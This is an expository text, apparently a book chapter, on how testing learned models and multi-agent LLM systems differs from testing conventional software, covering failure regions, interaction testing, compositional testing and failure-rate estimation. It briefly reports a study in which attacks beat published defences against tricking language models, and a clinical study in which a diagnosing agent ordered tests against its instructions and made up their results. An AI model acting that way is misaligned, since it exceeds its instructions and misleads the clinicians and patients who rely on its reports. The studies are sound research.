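A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and calculates with those lists. The calculation is continuous, so a tiny change in the numbers would usually cause a small change in the model's scores for possible next words. But users type words, and they can't type something a thousandth of the way from "open" to "close". Even the smallest change to a prompt, such as a different word or comma, may change the numbers a lot.

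The output also changes in jumps. A model that always picks the top-scoring word answers "yes" when "yes" scores 0.501 and "no" scores 0.499, and a slight change in the scores reverses the answer. A reworded prompt can therefore change a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, and researchers have measured this effect in AI agents. Parnas's description of software as having very many separate states, with no smooth path between them, fits a chatbot better than an image classifier.

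Attackers can search through wordings just as they search through pixel changes. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates close to zero. The developers had tested mainly against known attacks, and those results were weak evidence of how the defences would handle wordings designed to beat them.

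### The shape of failure regions

A test is more useful when failing inputs lie close together, because it can reveal a whole group of them. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, reported work with Paul Ammann that mapped where some programs failed. The programs came from an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from a single specification. Each version had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor.

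Ammann and Knight mapped failure regions by taking an input that caused a failure and varying two of its numbers over a fine grid while keeping the others fixed. They mapped one fault, found with an input of 15 radar points (30 numbers), using grid points 0.2 apart. Another fault required grid points 0.000001 apart. If the two regions cover about the same number of grid points, the first has about 40 billion times the area of the second. Both were "solid rather than diffuse", meaning that the program failed at every grid point inside the boundary.

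Ammann and Knight wanted to use the small size of failure regions to make programs more reliable. When a check rejects the program's answer, the computer moves each radar point to a random spot on a tiny circle around it and reruns the program. Radar is inaccurate anyway, so the altered data are just as valid as the originals. In their tests, larger circles made a second failure less likely, because the new points were more likely to fall outside the failure region. The method uses a small change to turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is the reverse of an adversarial example.

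*The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993) mapped the faults in two programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor. Each of the 30 faults filled a connected region of inputs, though many of the regions were angular and elongated. Bishop attributed these shapes to how the programs worked. If a program calculates the reactor's power from several readings and then mishandles a certain range of power, it fails for every combination of readings that gives a power in that range, and these combinations form a band. Later steps can remove parts of the band. For example, if the program raises an alarm when any one of several checks fails, a correct alarm from one check hides a missing alarm from another.

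The failure region of the mistyped 8 in the braking program has a similar shape, a curved band on a map of speed and distance. Bishop also showed that one fault can produce many separate failure regions if the output of a program's earlier steps jumps or is the same for very different inputs. The reactor programs were fairly simple, and Bishop noted that many of their faults were large ones found during development, so the faults that remain in finished software may look different.

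When Bishop changed the readings in small random steps, as they would change in a real reactor, the chance of failure on the next step dropped quickly as the run of correct outputs grew longer. This is because failing inputs form connected regions, so the input is still close to the failure region when a program has just recovered from a failure. After many correct steps, the input has probably moved away.

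Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, divide failure regions into blocks, strips and scattered points. In their strip example, a program takes two inputs between 0 and 10 and checks whether x + y is more than 3 instead of 4. It fails on a diagonal strip covering 3.5% of the possible inputs. If the program is right when both inputs are 2.2, testing 2.1 for both would add almost no information. Wong's lecture slides, also titled *Adaptive Random Testing* (2012), give an example of scattered points, in which a program uses the wrong formula only when both inputs are multiples of 10. On whole numbers it fails one time in a hundred, but a correct answer with both inputs at 19 is no evidence that the program is right with both at 20. Wong describes blocks and strips as more common than scattered points.

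Testers can take advantage of this by spreading their tests out. Chen and colleagues chose each new test from ten random candidates, taking the one furthest from all earlier tests. They put faults into 12 short numerical programs, and this method found the first failure sooner on average in all 12. For one program the average number of tests fell from 1,431 to 686, but for two others it fell by less than 2%.

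Failure regions in ReLU networks are also solid. Within one activation pattern, the network's scores are linear, so the inputs on which a wrong label beats the right one form a flat-sided block, and blocks from neighbouring patterns can join up. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches along the direction of attack rather than isolated pockets. These regions differ from those in specified software in where they lie. In the unit with 150,528 inputs, the failing inputs fill everything beyond a flat boundary, but that boundary lies within one colour step of pictures the unit handles correctly, in a direction that random tests almost never take. With so many possible directions, spreading the tests out does not help much.

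Failures of systems that work with language can't be mapped as regions of inputs, so people have to group them by meaning. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) examines a car's voice assistant that uses the language model GPT-5. The researchers had a language model summarise each possible failure, grouped the summaries automatically and showed the groups to a specialist at BMW, who looked at 20 tests per group and judged all the types realistic. After merging related groups, the researchers had six types of failure. One example request, "Turn off the ambient light and the reading light in the back right", combines two commands with one location. Engineers can use these groups to see which kinds of request are risky, but can't conclude that every similar request will fail, as they can for inputs within a program's mapped failure region.

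### Inputs that testers treat as equivalent

Testers cannot try every speed, so they divide the speeds into groups, called *equivalence classes*, and test one speed from each. They assume that if the system handles one speed in a class correctly, it handles the others correctly too (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*).

The assumption can be wrong even for a very simple program. Suppose a tester divides speeds up to 40 metres per second and distances up to 100 metres into ten classes each, and tests every combination of the speeds 4, 8, 12 and so on with the distances 10, 20, 30 and so on. These 100 tests catch the mistyped 8, because at 12 metres per second the program does not brake for an obstacle 10 metres away. They miss a mistyped 6.1, because none of them falls in the thin band of inputs where that fault makes the program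 wrong. At 32 metres per second, the faulty program starts to brake about 84 metres from the obstacle instead of 85, and a car that can brake at only 6 m/s² hits it at about 4 metres per second.

Testers of ordinary software reduce this risk by choosing values on either side of each boundary in the requirement, here 85.3 metres and slightly more or less. They can also read the program to find the boundaries in its code. Testers of a pedestrian detector cannot find usable boundaries in either the requirement or the weights.

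Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, treat equivalence classes for a neural network as beliefs that a new test can overturn. Experts might believe that a network detects the car in front equally well in all pictures of straight roads in sunny weather. A sunny picture in which snow covers the road and the network misses a white car would overturn that belief. Engineers can then either retrain the network until it handles the picture or split the class, separating snowy roads from clear ones and white cars from others.

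Splitting a class of inputs requires more tests, and Cheng and Yan calculated how many. With 50 two-way distinctions, such as day or night, covering every combination would take 2^50 tests, or about 10^15, while covering every pair of values takes at most 4,900. If the engineers then split one value into two, they need at most 98 more tests to cover all the pairs again. Each split adds few tests, but the method doesn't estimate how many more splits the engineers will need.

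Some researchers use a second learned model, rather than experts, to divide the inputs into classes. *Input Distribution Coverage* describes a method in which a network learns to compress each input into a few numbers, and testers treat ranges of those numbers as the classes. This works without a specification, but testers have to trust that the compressed numbers keep the differences that matter for failures.

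For both programs and learned models, grouping inputs into a class therefore assumes that the component treats them the same way. An engineer can often check this for a program by reading the branches or by proving that the program handles every input in the class correctly. For a small network, an engineer can use the range calculations described earlier. For a large network whose task has no specification, the only check is more testing.

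### The interaction rule

Even with classes, the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo asked how many conditions have to coincide before a program fails. Their example is a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. Any test that includes both conditions will find the failure, because the failure region spans the full range of every other setting. Bishop saw this in one of the reactor programs. A fault that caused a failure in about one in 10,000 random tests filled some of the two-input maps completely, because it depended on only one or two inputs and Bishop had fixed those at failing values.

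One test can check many pairs at once. A car has to cope with day and night, dry and wet roads, and light and heavy traffic, which makes eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Time | Road | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | light |
| 2 | day | wet | heavy |
| 3 | night | dry | heavy |
| 4 | night | wet | light |

A failure that happens on wet roads at night shows up in test 4, but one that also needs heavy traffic doesn't show up in any test. How much the tests reveal therefore depends on how many conditions real failures need.

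In 2004, Kuhn and colleagues compared evidence from several kinds of software. Wallace and Kuhn had earlier reviewed 15 years of US medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, 109 had enough detail to identify the conditions that caused the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these failures, because only three needed more than two conditions. The most complex needed four. In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the reported failures, and none needed more than six. Where a report was unclear, the researchers counted the doubtful conditions as necessary, so some failures counted as needing six conditions may have needed fewer. The 2004 study added 329 error reports from a NASA system for storing and processing scientific data, and none of those failures needed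 more than six conditions either.

Some well-known accidents needed only one condition. Kuhn and colleagues count the Ariane 5 failure among them, because a horizontal speed greater than the previous rocket's was enough to cause it. Another was the warship USS Yorktown's network failure, which happened when a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls this pattern the *interaction rule* in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. Kuhn and colleagues show how much it could reduce testing. A device with 20 inputs of 10 values each has 10^20 combinations of settings, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take about three million years. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the 20 inputs and 10,000 ways to set each four, which gives 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test sets all 20 inputs and covers 4,845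 of these combinations, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no combination were repeated. Some repetition is unavoidable, and the researchers estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover all the four-way combinations.

If no failure needs more than four conditions, these 20,000 tests would find every failure that all 10^20 would find. This reduction depends on each input having only ten values that matter. Most real inputs have far more, so testers must group them into equivalence classes, and the guarantee then depends on how well the classes are chosen. The two typing mistakes in the braking program each need two conditions, a speed and a distance. A test of every pair of classes found the 8 but missed the 6.1. The wolfSSL fault needs just one condition, a message of more than about 4.3 billion bytes, but a tester whose longest class is "more than a million bytes" might never send one that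 long. The rule limits how many inputs a failure depends on, but it doesn't help testers choose which values of those inputs to try. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may not suit software whose failures depend on the order of events.

The counts are also limited to failures that somebody noticed, reported and described well enough to diagnose, and 233 of the 342 recalls lacked enough detail. A failure that needed ten conditions would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it would be less likely to appear in such records. According to NIST, several studies have found that testing all four-way to six-way combinations catches every fault that exhaustive testing catches. These studies are better evidence because exhaustive testing does not overlook complex failures, but it is feasible only for systems with few combinations. NIST also says there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

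### Whether the rule holds for learned models

Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, attribute the rule to how people write programs. Most branches depend on one or two conditions, and few depend on many. Their model uses the distribution of conditions in a program's branches and the share of combinations that testing has covered, and it closely reproduces the recorded pattern of failures. If they are right, there is little reason to expect the rule to hold in a network, where each unit adds up all the inputs it receives.

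The rule fails badly for the unit with 150,528 inputs. Its total has to fall by 100 times the size of a weight before the unit fails, and changing six pixel values moves the total by at most six times that size, even if each value goes from one end of its range to the other. So no combination of six values can cause the failure, though 25,500 small changes can. Some failures of real networks need far fewer changes, because some pixels matter far more than others. In 2017 Jiawei Su and colleagues showed that changing a single pixel could change the label a network gave to many small pictures.

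The rule holds automatically for a network with few inputs. The cruise controller in *Closing the Loop* has five inputs, so none of its failures can depend on more than five. With ten classes for each input, 100,000 tests would cover every combination of classes, but the classes might still be too wide.

For cameras, testers would use conditions such as the weather, the time of day or the colour of a vehicle, rather than treat each pixel as a condition. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an accident in which several conditions coincided and a camera failed to recognise a white truck. The paper argues that measuring which combinations of conditions the data contain makes more sense than applying the coverage rules for aircraft software.

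Researchers have applied interaction testing to neural networks since at least *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018), and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes that engineers have recently begun to use it on large language models. As *TestifAI* (2026), a study of image classifiers, points out, interaction testing assumes that most failures involve only a few changes. Using the method does not show that this assumption is true. Earlier work on neural networks had used it to produce varied tests, not to find out how combinations of changes affect a network's behaviour.

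Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright pictures of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 44% at 45 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees. They described each picture by four properties: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dark the picture was, and where a second network placed it on a map of similar pictures. They then separated the pictures whose pairs of property values had all appeared in the training data from those with at least one new pair. At 45 degrees, the network correctly labelled 49% of the pictures with only familiar pairs and 18% of the others.

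New pairs were therefore a warning sign, but the network still got half of the familiar-looking pictures wrong. Rotation itself was not one of the four properties, and when the researchers left out the second network's map, the link between new pairs and errors disappeared. Interaction testing can only find combinations of properties that someone has listed. Later work also had mixed results. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked at combinations of two, three and four properties in six data sets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer, and found that how well coverage anticipated errors depended heavily on the data.

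*M³-Test* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about pictures, comes closest to testing the rule. It altered both the picture and the wording of the question, ran every combination, and measured which failures a smaller selection of tests would have missed. It also shows how much the guarantee depends on how testers describe a change. For example, there might be five ways to alter a picture and five ways to alter a question, each at four strengths. If testers treat "picture alteration" and "question alteration" as two inputs with 20 values each, testing all pairs takes 400 tests. If they treat the type and strength of each change as four separate inputs, a much smaller set covers all pairs but leaves out most combinations of three or four. An experiment with at most four inputs cannot show whether a limit of six holds.

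None of these studies counted how many conditions each failure needed across a large collection of a learned model's failures, as the 2004 study did for programs, and nobody appears to have published such a count. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that could produce one. It runs many tests on a conventional system and uses the results to infer short rules for when the system fails. According to one rule, an aircraft's autopilot will not reach its target height if, for the first 300 seconds, the nose points down and the throttle is nearly closed. That failure needs two conditions, and the aircraft's handbook confirmed that the pilot has to avoid both. The method needs only the inputs and a verdict on each test, so it could also work on a neural network. Its rules were right about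 83% of the time on average, so some of the counts would be wrong.

A count for learned models would also need a definition of when conditions cause a failure. The microwave fails every time the power is set to "High" and the time is 20 minutes. A camera system might miss a white truck in bright light one day and recognise a similar truck in similar light the next, because the pictures differ in ways that no one has listed. The listed conditions would then only make a failure more likely, and adding more conditions might improve the prediction without ever making it certain.

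## Testing the parts and predicting the whole

Testers can also reduce the number of cases by testing a program's parts separately. Suppose a program has three steps, each with 20 paths. The whole program has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 paths, but 60 tests are enough to try every path of every step. Engineers call this *compositional testing*, and it works only if correct steps always make a correct program.

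### When correct steps make a correct program

Kästner and colleagues describe a tax program with three steps. Suppose the income step must output the person's true income, the deductions step must output a tenth of the income it receives, and the last step must output the numbers it receives. An engineer can then work out from these specifications what the return must show for any income, without running the program.

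The argument assumes that each step meets its specification on every input its precondition allows, and that each step's output satisfies the next step's precondition. The second assumption can fail even when every step is correct. If a shopkeeper loses 8,000 in a year, the first step correctly outputs −8,000. A deductions step whose specification covers only incomes of zero or more might then output −800 without violating its specification.

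If both assumptions hold, the return is always right. If one step breaks its specification, engineers can trace the wrong return to that step, as in the earlier example. Repairing one step also cannot make another wrong. A deductions step that is right for every income stays right when it starts to receive the true income.

A repair can make a result worse only if another step is also faulty. Suppose the income step outputs 40,000 instead of 50,000, and the deductions step wrongly takes an eighth of the income. The deduction is 5,000, which is correct by luck. Repairing the income step raises the deduction to 6,250. As Kästner and colleagues note, the second fault was already there, and testing the deductions step alone would have revealed it.

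### Three models that write one caption

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captions photographs using three learned models. A visual detector scores how likely each of 1,000 common words is to apply to the photograph. A language model, much simpler than those behind today's chatbots, has no access to the photograph and turns the likely words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

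The system captioned one picture of a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a fairly low score of 0.57. The language model had built an odd sentence around it and ranked that sentence 108th of 500, and the reranker had chosen it despite the low score. Each model contributed to the mistake, and no specification determines how much of it each should have prevented.

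A second example shows that a repair can introduce a new error. The system captioned a picture "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. The researchers took "computer" off the detector's list and gave full scores to the words that did apply, including "glasses". The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it added a person.

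In the tax program this cannot happen if the other steps are correct, because a correct deductions step is right for every true income. The language model has no such guarantee. Its developers fitted it to captions that people had written, so it tends to produce ordinary sentences, and an accurate list of words for an unusual picture can lead to a worse caption than an inaccurate one. Kästner and colleagues add that some models learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. If developers then correct those mistakes, the models still compensate for them.

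To find out which model to improve first, Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct the output of one model at a time for 1,000 photographs. The rest of the system then ran on the corrected output, and other workers judged the resulting captions.

| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's words for activities | 57.1% |
| The detector's words for objects | 69.1% |
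| All the detector's words | 68.0% |
| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| The output of all three models | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker, but the reverse was true. Correcting the words for activities reduced the number of good captions by seven in 1,000 photographs, which could be due to chance.

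The averages were more predictable than the two examples suggest. Correcting the three models separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, and correcting all of them together gained 29.1. An engineer could have estimated the combined gain from the separate ones, but not which photographs would get a worse caption. Even measuring the separate gains required running the whole system, because testing the detector alone doesn't show how many captions its errors make worse.

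The difficulty comes from the task, since a hand-written program that picked the best sentence for a list of words would have no specification either. The ARGO car's programmers set several limits in their pedestrian detector by experiment. If they improved the step that finds vertical edges, a later limit that suited the old edges might make the detector miss more pedestrians.

Learned models can also combine reliably with other parts when their tasks have specifications. Suppose a tool proves that the learned cruise controller keeps its gap whenever the distance reading is within half a metre of the true distance, and the radar's specification guarantees that accuracy. The two then work together for the same reason the steps of the tax program do.

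### Changing anything changes everything

In 2015 engineers at Google described a related problem as "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so adding, removing or changing one may change the weights on all the others.

Suppose developers train a model to estimate rents from floor area and number of rooms. In the training examples, the rent is always 20 euros per square metre and every room measures 20 square metres. Training might produce the formula 10 × area + 200 × rooms, which gives the correct 1,200 euros for a flat of 60 square metres with three rooms. If the developers remove the number of rooms and train again, the weight on area doubles to 20. If they keep both inputs and landlords start letting open-plan flats, the model estimates only 800 euros for a 60-square-metre flat with one room. The developers can't test whether the weight on area is right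 without knowing the weight on rooms.

### Systems built from several agents

Developers now build many systems from several *agents*, language models that each have a role and exchange messages in ordinary language. Choosing the best model for each role may not produce the best system, even though the roles resemble the steps of the tax program.

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, built a diagnostic system from separately tested parts, using records of patients who had abdominal pain. They divided diagnosis into ordering tests, interpreting the results and naming the disease. They used half of the records to find the best of eight models for each job, then tested the three winners together on the other 1,190 patients. This combination got 67.7% of the diagnoses right. The best other combination got 77.4%, and the best single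 model, doing all three jobs, got 75.6%.

The combination failed mainly where one agent handed over to the next. The agent that ordered tests sometimes stopped before it had essential information. The diagnosing agent then tried to order tests itself, against its instructions, and made up the results. It did this for 165 patients, compared with 5 in the best system. In the first round, it had diagnosed well using information it had gathered itself, so nobody had tested it on another model's incomplete work.

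Part of the problem was a badly specified measure. Bedi and colleagues chose the test-ordering agent by how much of the medical guidelines it covered per test ordered, which rewards ordering few tests. Across all their systems, this score had almost no relationship with correct diagnoses.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the loss at handovers directly. They had 21 open-weight language models solve mathematical problems in stages. Each later stage received either only the previous stage's output or that output and the original problem. The largest loss was for gemma-3-12B, which solved 15.0% of one set of problems when later stages received only the previous output, 55.5% when they also received the original problem, and 79.5% when it answered in a single step.

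Much of the loss came from information that a stage left out. A model told to list a problem's numbers and its question might reduce "Anna has twice as many apples as Ben, and together they have 36" to "2, 36, how many does Anna have?" In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues also told the stage to keep "every relationship stated between them", and the loss for gemma-3-12B fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. The added instruction works like a better specification of what one stage must pass to the next.

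The experiment also produced a counterpart to the teddy bear example. When only one stage could see the original problem again, showing it to the stage after the poor handover helped most. Showing it to the stage before the handover made results worse than no help, by 0.5 to 7 points, for all seven models on one set of problems and for three of the seven on the other. Bu and colleagues then wrote a rule to predict which stages would lose accuracy and tested it on new systems. Four of its predictions differed from those of a simpler rule. Three of the four were wrong, and the test of the fourth was void. They recommend measuring the loss one stage at a time.

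Agents can have the same trouble when the parts they build are ordinary code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two coding agents one new feature each to add to the same program. People had already written a joint solution, which showed that the features could work together. Over 652 tasks, agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partner was doing. Newer models may do better, but coordination remains difficult. In *WideSWE* (2026), the best of seven set-ups succeeded on 42.5% of 120 real tasks, each of which required matching changes to several code collections.

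Researchers also struggle to assign blame for these failures. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts examine seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows one failure to have several labels because causes can interact, as they did for the blender.

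The evidence does not show that the whole system is unpredictable. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into systems of agents and measured how much each agent passed on. If three agents in a chain pass on 80%, 50% and 90% of an error, their method predicts that 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of it will reach the final answer. When agents are connected by several routes, the method adds up the error predicted to arrive by each route. It tracks four types of error at once.

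Yu and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects on new questions using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler formula that ignored the agents between the first error and the final answer. The size of the effect was harder to predict: the predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the simpler formula was only slightly worse. The method predicts how strongly an inserted error spreads, but not how often the system answers wrongly.

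Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, were similarly better at predicting which arrangement of agents would work best than how well it would perform. Across 260 set-ups, the effect of using several agents ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate jobs, to a 70% decline on planning, where each step depends on the last. A formula fitted to these results explained only 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the set-ups held back from the fitting.

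### Correct programs that clash

Ordinary programs can also fail when combined. A *feature interaction* is unexpected behaviour that appears only when engineers combine parts that work correctly alone. Telephone companies encountered this problem in the early 1990s, as they added features to their networks. Call waiting alerts a person on the phone to a second call, and call forwarding sends that call to another number. Both respond to a call on a busy line, and neither specification defines which feature should take priority.

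Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for the website software WordPress. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" in a blog post with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. Each works on an original post, but if the second runs first, it turns the last two characters of "[:weather:]" into a face, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the rest.

Better specifications would not easily solve this. If each plugin required an untouched post, no one could use two together. If each had to cope with any change another plugin might make, its developers could promise almost nothing about the result. Someone could find the clash by comparing the two plugins, but 20 plugins form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations.

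Parts can also interact through the physical world. Suppose a heating controller warms a room to 22 degrees, and a window controller opens the window when the room is above 21. Both follow their rules, and the heating runs all day with the window open. To predict such effects in general, engineers would have to model the house's layout and airflow. Kästner and colleagues quote the software engineer Michael Jackson's remark that "the physical world has no compositionality".

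Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws a broader conclusion, that safety is a property of a whole system and not of its parts. A part can be reliable, always doing what its specification requires, and still help to cause an accident. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that sensors in the landing legs produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Such signals were normal, and the software did what its requirements stated.

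These clashes happen between parts that people kept separate. In large scientific simulations, the separation itself can break down. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, blames three techniques that developers cannot entirely avoid:

- *parameterization*, which replaces a process too complicated to calculate with a simple formula that has adjustable numbers
- *tuning*, which adjusts those numbers until the results of the whole simulation look right
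- *kludging*, which adds a patch because it works, even if nobody fully understands why

Suppose the ocean part of a climate simulation makes the planet 0.5 degrees too warm. The developers compare only the global temperature with measurements, and adjust the cloud part until the total is right. The cloud part now cools the planet by 0.5 degrees too much. When another team corrects the ocean part, the simulation becomes 0.5 degrees too cold. As with the teddy bear, improving one part makes the whole worse, even though people wrote every step of this program.

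Philosophers disagree about how far such simulations allow separate tests. *Verification and Validation of Simulations Against Holism* (Jebeile and Ardourel, 2019) discusses Eric Winsberg's argument that scientists cannot in practice separate whether the computer solves the equations accurately from whether the equations describe the world.

### Parts inside a single network

A network trained in one piece also has parts: its layers and units. Engineers can run a layer alone and check its arithmetic, but they have no requirement to compare the result with. The gap rule, for example, is a requirement for the whole cruise controller, and nobody specified what its third layer should do.

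A rule for the whole network does not determine rules for its units. The small network for "exclusive or" described earlier has one unit that counts the inputs that are on and another that detects when both are on. A second network also gives the right answer for all four pairs of inputs, but its units are different. One outputs x₁ − x₂ and the other outputs x₂ − x₁, with negative values replaced by 0, and the network adds the two. If an engineer replaces the first unit of the second network with the counting unit, the answer for inputs 0 and 1 becomes 1 + 1 = 2, because the counting unit works only with the units that training fitted to it.

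Parts of two programs may not be interchangeable either, for example if one stores amounts in euros and the other in cents. But programmers can choose the unit before they write the parts. In a network, training determines such conventions, and another training run may produce different ones.

Engineers can still work out requirements for a network's layers after training. In the range calculation described earlier, one unit's output stayed between 0 and 1.12 for a given range of speeds and distances. If a tool finds such a range for every unit in the first layer, it can check the later layers for all values in those ranges without analyzing the first layer again. Engineers could then retrain the first layer, and the check would still hold as long as the new outputs stayed within those ranges. This compositional reasoning inside a network needs a requirement for the whole network, and in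 large networks the ranges are often too wide to be useful.

Separate testing is a stronger candidate for a difference in kind than the number of paths or the continuity of the inputs. When engineers train a network in one piece, its layers have no requirements set beforehand to test them against, and more effort would not change that. But this difference depends on whether people gave each part its own job or adjusted the parts together until the whole worked, not on whether the software was learned or specified. The learned cruise controller has its own rule, so engineers can test it separately, like the deductions step of the tax program. The cloud part of a tuned simulation is closer to a layer of a network, although it has a name and a physical meaning that help people judge it.

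Developers of learned systems can therefore choose how much to test separately. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo combined 18 learned models with separate jobs, while other researchers have trained a single network to compute a steering angle from camera images. Kästner and colleagues point out that programmers have to divide a problem because people can think about only so much at once, a limit machine learning does not have. Dividing the problem still gives testers more places to look for failures, even if the parts do not combine perfectly.

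### Remedies for both types of component

Engineers use three main remedies for clashes between parts, and all three work whether the parts are written or learned. The first is isolation. Android phones largely prevent apps from reading each other's files or memory, and apps communicate through channels that the operating system controls. Isolation helps only until the parts have to work together. The agents in *CooperBench* worked in separate copies of the program, but their changes could still clash when the researchers merged them.

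Another remedy is a fixed rule for resolving conflicts, which engineers can set without knowing which conflicts will arise. If a car's cruise control, emergency braking and map suggest different speeds, the car can always take the lowest. If several Android apps can play a video, the phone asks the user to choose. But a rule that suits one situation may be wrong in another. Taking the lowest speed is safe in most traffic but could be dangerous if a faulty part suggests a near stop on a motorway.

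In systems of learned models, the rule for combining results can itself be learned. The captioning system's reranker, a learned model, combined the other two models' results and still chose the blender. A central agent that checks other agents' work has a similar role. Kim and colleagues found that agents working independently multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked results before combining them.

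The third remedy is to test the whole system. For ordinary software, a plugin's developers can supply a test that must pass whatever other plugins are installed, so that a website's owner can find conflicts between plugins before readers do. For the captioning system, testers could check that captions stay short whichever objects the detector finds. Bedi and colleagues want regulators to require evidence about whole medical systems, not just the accuracy of their parts.

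System tests bring back the problem that compositional testing was meant to avoid. A tester who can no longer rely on tests of the parts has to test all 8,000 paths of the three-step program instead of 60. A real system has far more paths, so testers can try only a sample of the cases it will have to handle in use, as they do with a single large network.

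## Estimating the failure rate from tests

Engineers can estimate how often a component fails from a sample of cases, even if the sample does not show which inputs cause the failures. They draw inputs at random from the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Then they run the component on each input and count the wrong outputs. They call this a *black-box test* because it does not require looking inside the component. They would test the ARGO car's hand-written pedestrian detector the same way as a neural network built for that job.

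### The 3/n rule

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the inputs in the profile. Each random trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, the chance of 2,995 successes in a row is 0.999^2995, or just under 5%, and it is lower if p is higher. Engineers who see no failures in 2,995 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001.

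If a component fails each independent test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Engineers set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p to find the upper limit on the failure probability at 95% confidence. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/n. For 99% confidence they use 0.01, whose logarithm is about −4.6, so the limit is about 4.6/n. At 95% confidence, a component whose failure probability exceeds the limit would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the tested component is within the limit, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

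The students' missile-defence programs described earlier provide a check on the rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. By the rule, a program that passes them should fail on less than 3/200, or 1.5%, of such inputs. In a million further random tests, the worst program failed on 0.97% and six never failed.

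Learned models for perception usually fail often enough for engineers to estimate their failure rate directly. If a network mislabels 200 of 10,000 test pictures, its error rate on pictures from the same distribution is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

### Failure rates too low to test for

For a component that runs all the time, engineers count hours instead of trials. To be 99% confident that a cruise controller fails less than once per 1,000 hours, they need 4,600 hours without a failure, or about 190 days. Aviation authorities expect failures that could destroy a large aircraft to be far rarer, at about one per 10^9 flight hours.

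| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free running time at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 125 days | 190 days |
| One per 10^6 hours | 340 years | 525 years |
| One per 10^9 hours | 340,000 years | 525,000 years |

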